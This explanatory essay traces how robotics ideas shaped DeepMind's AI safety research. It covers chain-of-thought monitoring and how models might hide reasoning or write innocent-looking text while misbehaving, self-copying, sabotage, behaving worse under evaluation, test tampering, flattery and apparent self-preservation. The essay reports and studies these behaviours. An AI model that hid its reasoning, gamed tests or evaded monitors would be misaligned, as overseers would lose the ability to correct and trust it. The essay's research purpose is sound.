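Shah is more optimistic than many people in AI safety, and his reasons have little to do with robots. He told 80,000 Hours that the kinds of techniques AI companies already use will probably prevent catastrophic misalignment. He accepts that training could easily teach a model to deceive. But he guesses that companies will train models by reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week or a month at most, so he would expect such a model to cheat for a high score within that time. Taking over the world requires a much longer-range goal. Shah knows of no argument that rules out a model generalising from short-term cheating to such a goal, but he does not expect it by default.

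He also thinks researchers will see many problems coming and can work on them in advance. The good behaviour of current models does not reassure him, because the problems that first worried him arise when models become too capable for people to follow.

Shah and Farquhar write that their team used to prefer conceptual methods that might work for superhuman AI, and avoided working on Gemini's immediate problems because it considered them a poor guide to future risks. The team now thinks current models are similar enough to the ones that will speed up AI research for progress on Gemini to carry over to them.

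Some of Shah's arguments resemble ideas from robotics. He objects to binding safety commitments because a rule written in advance cannot adapt to new evidence, and a determined company will find a way round it. A few years ago, he said, many researchers wanted to add alignment research to models' training data so that the models could help with such research. Many would now remove it because it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or evade safeguards. A company bound by the old advice would be doing harm. "Inverse Reward Design" makes much the same point about a reward function whose designer did not anticipate lava. Shah did not draw the comparison, and someone with no knowledge of robotics could make his argument after seeing a regulation go out of date. He favours outside auditors with detailed access to companies.

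Shah's approach to testing includes a safety margin like the one in a robot's safety filter. He argued that Google can rely on tests of an earlier model if it sets its warning thresholds well below the level it considers dangerous. If danger begins at a score of 60 on some test and scores rise by at most 5 points between tests, a threshold of 55 is low enough. The car's safety filter similarly braked slightly early to allow for the distance covered between checks. Physics limits that distance, but only past experience suggests that AI capabilities will not jump. Shah expects progress to stay smooth relative to computing power and labour, even if AI research by AI makes it much faster in calendar time. Tests would then have to become more frequent.

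### Reading a model's reasoning

DeepMind's most distinctive recent safety work concerns the *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model writes before it gives an answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should have automated monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. When a model cheats or sabotages a task, the text often makes this explicit, with phrases such as "Let's hack". Shah was one of the paper's three senior authors, and Dragan was among the other 38 authors.

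The argument depends on how nearly all frontier models work. They are *transformers*, which pass information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. Within one pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it down and then reads it. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of reasoning, a problem with 1,000 steps that each depend on the last takes at least ten passes, and the model must write something down between them. The most serious harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, probably require long reasoning of this kind.

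This shows only that some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. People can usually understand that reasoning because models first learn from human writing. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning from habit but does not have to, so harmless-looking text is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had drawn attention to this weakness three months earlier. Shah and Farquhar recall that many researchers then considered the written reasoning too unfaithful to be useful. They reply that unfaithful reasoning tends to occur on easy tasks, where the model could have answered without it. They think this work helped persuade the industry to preserve readable reasoning. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the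 issue in the reports they publish with new models.

Korbak and colleagues warn that the opportunity to monitor models' written reasoning may not last. Longer reinforcement learning could make the reasoning unreadable to people, and new designs might let models reason without words. If developers reward reasoning that looks safe, models may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and still misbehave. This last risk is an example of the proxy-reward problem, with the monitor's verdict as the proxy. The problem is familiar throughout machine learning, and the paper supports its warning with research on language models.

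By September 2026 the warning had become topical. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers believed OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper, which asked developers to report such changes. An essay by Shah and Dragan for the DeepMind Institute calls for keeping AI reasoning visible so that people can watch for scheming and deception.

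Dragan had explained in the 2024 talk that she cared about visible reasoning because she feared models that can plan towards a goal in unfamiliar situations. People can monitor a model that plans in text, but not one that has learned to plan inside its network. She suggested that a model might learn to plan internally by learning to predict people, since a good way to predict someone's next action is to guess their goal and work out how they would pursue it. Robots in her lab predicted people this way, but engineers had written the goals and the planner separately and could inspect both. In her scenario, both are hidden in the network's weights, and later training might attach the planner to a goal nobody chose.

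### Evidence for each habit

In the table, a documented link means that a researcher or a company document names the robotics work as a source. A resemblance is a similarity that could equally well have come from machine learning, security engineering or another field.

| Habit | Robotics source | Visible trace | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the stated objective | Inverse reward design | Dragan applies the lava example to models trained on human feedback | Documented for Dragan's thinking, weak for company practice |
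| Human input as evidence | Assistance games, corrections, comparisons | Dragan describes learned rewards as a continuation of her students' work | Documented as her view, but RLHF also had other origins |
| Explicit model of the person | Boltzmann-rational model and studies of its errors | Dragan's 2023 talk on wrong human models | Documented for her, resemblance elsewhere |
| Attention to the loop | Cars, recommenders and chatbots | Dragan cites Carroll's work, and Google assesses harmful manipulation | Documented for the talk, resemblance for the assessments |
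| Tests with real users | User studies in most of the labs | DeepMind studies how AI help affects people who check facts | Resemblance |
| Worst-case guarantees | Safety filters | Monitors, shields and safety margins | Resemblance, with computer security named as a source |

All the documented links involve Dragan. This may partly reflect the kind of evidence available, because speakers looking back on their careers mention influences that they would have no reason to include in a technical paper.

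The row on attention to the loop needs some care. Google added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on it in the part on misuse, next to cyberattacks and weapons. The Berkeley chatbots, however, learned manipulation from users' ratings, with no malicious person involved. The report covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach separately, under alignment.

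A better match is MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a DeepMind training method. It trains an agent to do well on each step without regard to later rewards, while an overseer judges whether the step is part of a good long-term plan. According to Shah and Farquhar, this removes the incentive for multi-step cheating, even if the overseer would not notice it. Carroll's group had used clickbait to show that short-sightedness alone can backfire. If clickbait earns 1 now and loses 3 later, a system that counts only the immediate reward chooses it, but an overseer who foresees the loss scores it at −2. MONA fits the Berkeley analysis well, though nothing suggests that one led to the other.

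In the study of people checking facts, evidence gathered by an AI system helped them a lot. When the system also showed its reasoning and confidence, people trusted it too much and became less accurate. An HRI lab might easily have run this study, but Shah and Farquhar associate it with human-computer interaction, a larger field that has tested software on users for decades.

### What was lost and what was new

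The habit most clearly lost is keeping an explicit probability distribution over rewards, which standard RLHF replaces with a single reward model. Probabilities were manageable for five driving features or a few kinds of terrain, but nobody has an equally simple way to represent everything a chatbot's users might want. Monitors that flag uncertain cases preserve some of that uncertainty, but the model itself no longer has the same reason to ask as the robot in the first example.

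Much of DeepMind's current programme has no counterpart in the robot experiments. The robots in those experiments had not learned to hide their aims from the people in charge, and none behaved differently because it suspected a test. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini models sometimes behave worse when they recognise an evaluation. In the case they describe, the models did so because they thought it was a test of strategic skill. Their team has also tried to catch sabotage by placing models in situations taken from actual use.

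Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, was also new, since a robot with five weights doesn't need it. DeepMind's interpretability team first concentrated on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a network's activity into understandable parts. After mostly negative results on practical tasks, the team moved much of its effort to simpler tools such as probes, small classifiers that read the network's internal signals. Google now uses probes to help detect misuse of Gemini.

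Researchers still draw inferences from behaviour, but they now often study the machine's behaviour instead of a person's. In what DeepMind calls model forensics, they investigate whether a model's suspicious behaviour came from bad intent. One model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, but the cause turned out to be ambiguous instructions. In another project, DeepMind researchers proved that generally competent agents must contain a model of the world, and that it can be recovered from the agents' behaviour without assuming that the agents are strongly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown how hard it is to infer a person's aims without such assumptions. That difficulty remains, because the new result concerns an agent's beliefs about the world, not its aims.

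### Whether the habits help

The best argument for the robotics habits is that many current failures still come from bad objectives. Agents that tamper with tests and chatbots that flatter users are doing what training rewarded. Robotics researchers learned to ask which situations a reward had covered, what people could see when giving feedback, and how the machine might have influenced that feedback. The Berkeley experiments on user ratings revealed in simulation a danger that standard benchmarks missed, and OpenAI ran into a related one the following spring. Language models also make the old methods more practical because they can list the many things people care about, which robotics researchers had to write out by hand.

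The best argument against these habits is that they encourage researchers to think of the machine as a well-meaning partner that lacks information. Suppose the robot in the house-of-cards example is trained with rewards only for a tidy floor. It is 99 per cent sure that the person wants to keep the cards. Clearing them is worth 1 to the robot, while asking first is worth 0.01 × 1 − 0.1 = −0.09, because the person will almost certainly say no and asking takes off 0.1. Understanding the person better would give this robot more reason not to ask. More demonstrations or comparisons would help only if they changed what it is rewarded for.

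Worst-case analysis does not assume good will, but it can make a system seem safer than its definition of failure justifies. Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued in 2021 that AI safety researchers were wrong to reject the best practices of other engineering fields. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay written partly in reply, notes that almost nobody in AI safety proposes writing a specification. Without one, a guarantee covers only the failures someone thought to define. Those may be most of the important failures for a car, but they are probably a small part for a general assistant.

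Which argument is stronger depends on why a system fails. If it has misunderstood people or learned from misleading feedback, the robotics habits help developers look in the right places. If it understands people but pursues something else, developers need ways to detect and contain it, which DeepMind has drawn mainly from computer security and the study of language models. Dragan has come to worry more about the second kind of failure. Shah, who looked into many reported cases of scheming, told 80,000 Hours that most of them did not closely resemble a competent AI system pursuing an ambitious goal of its own.
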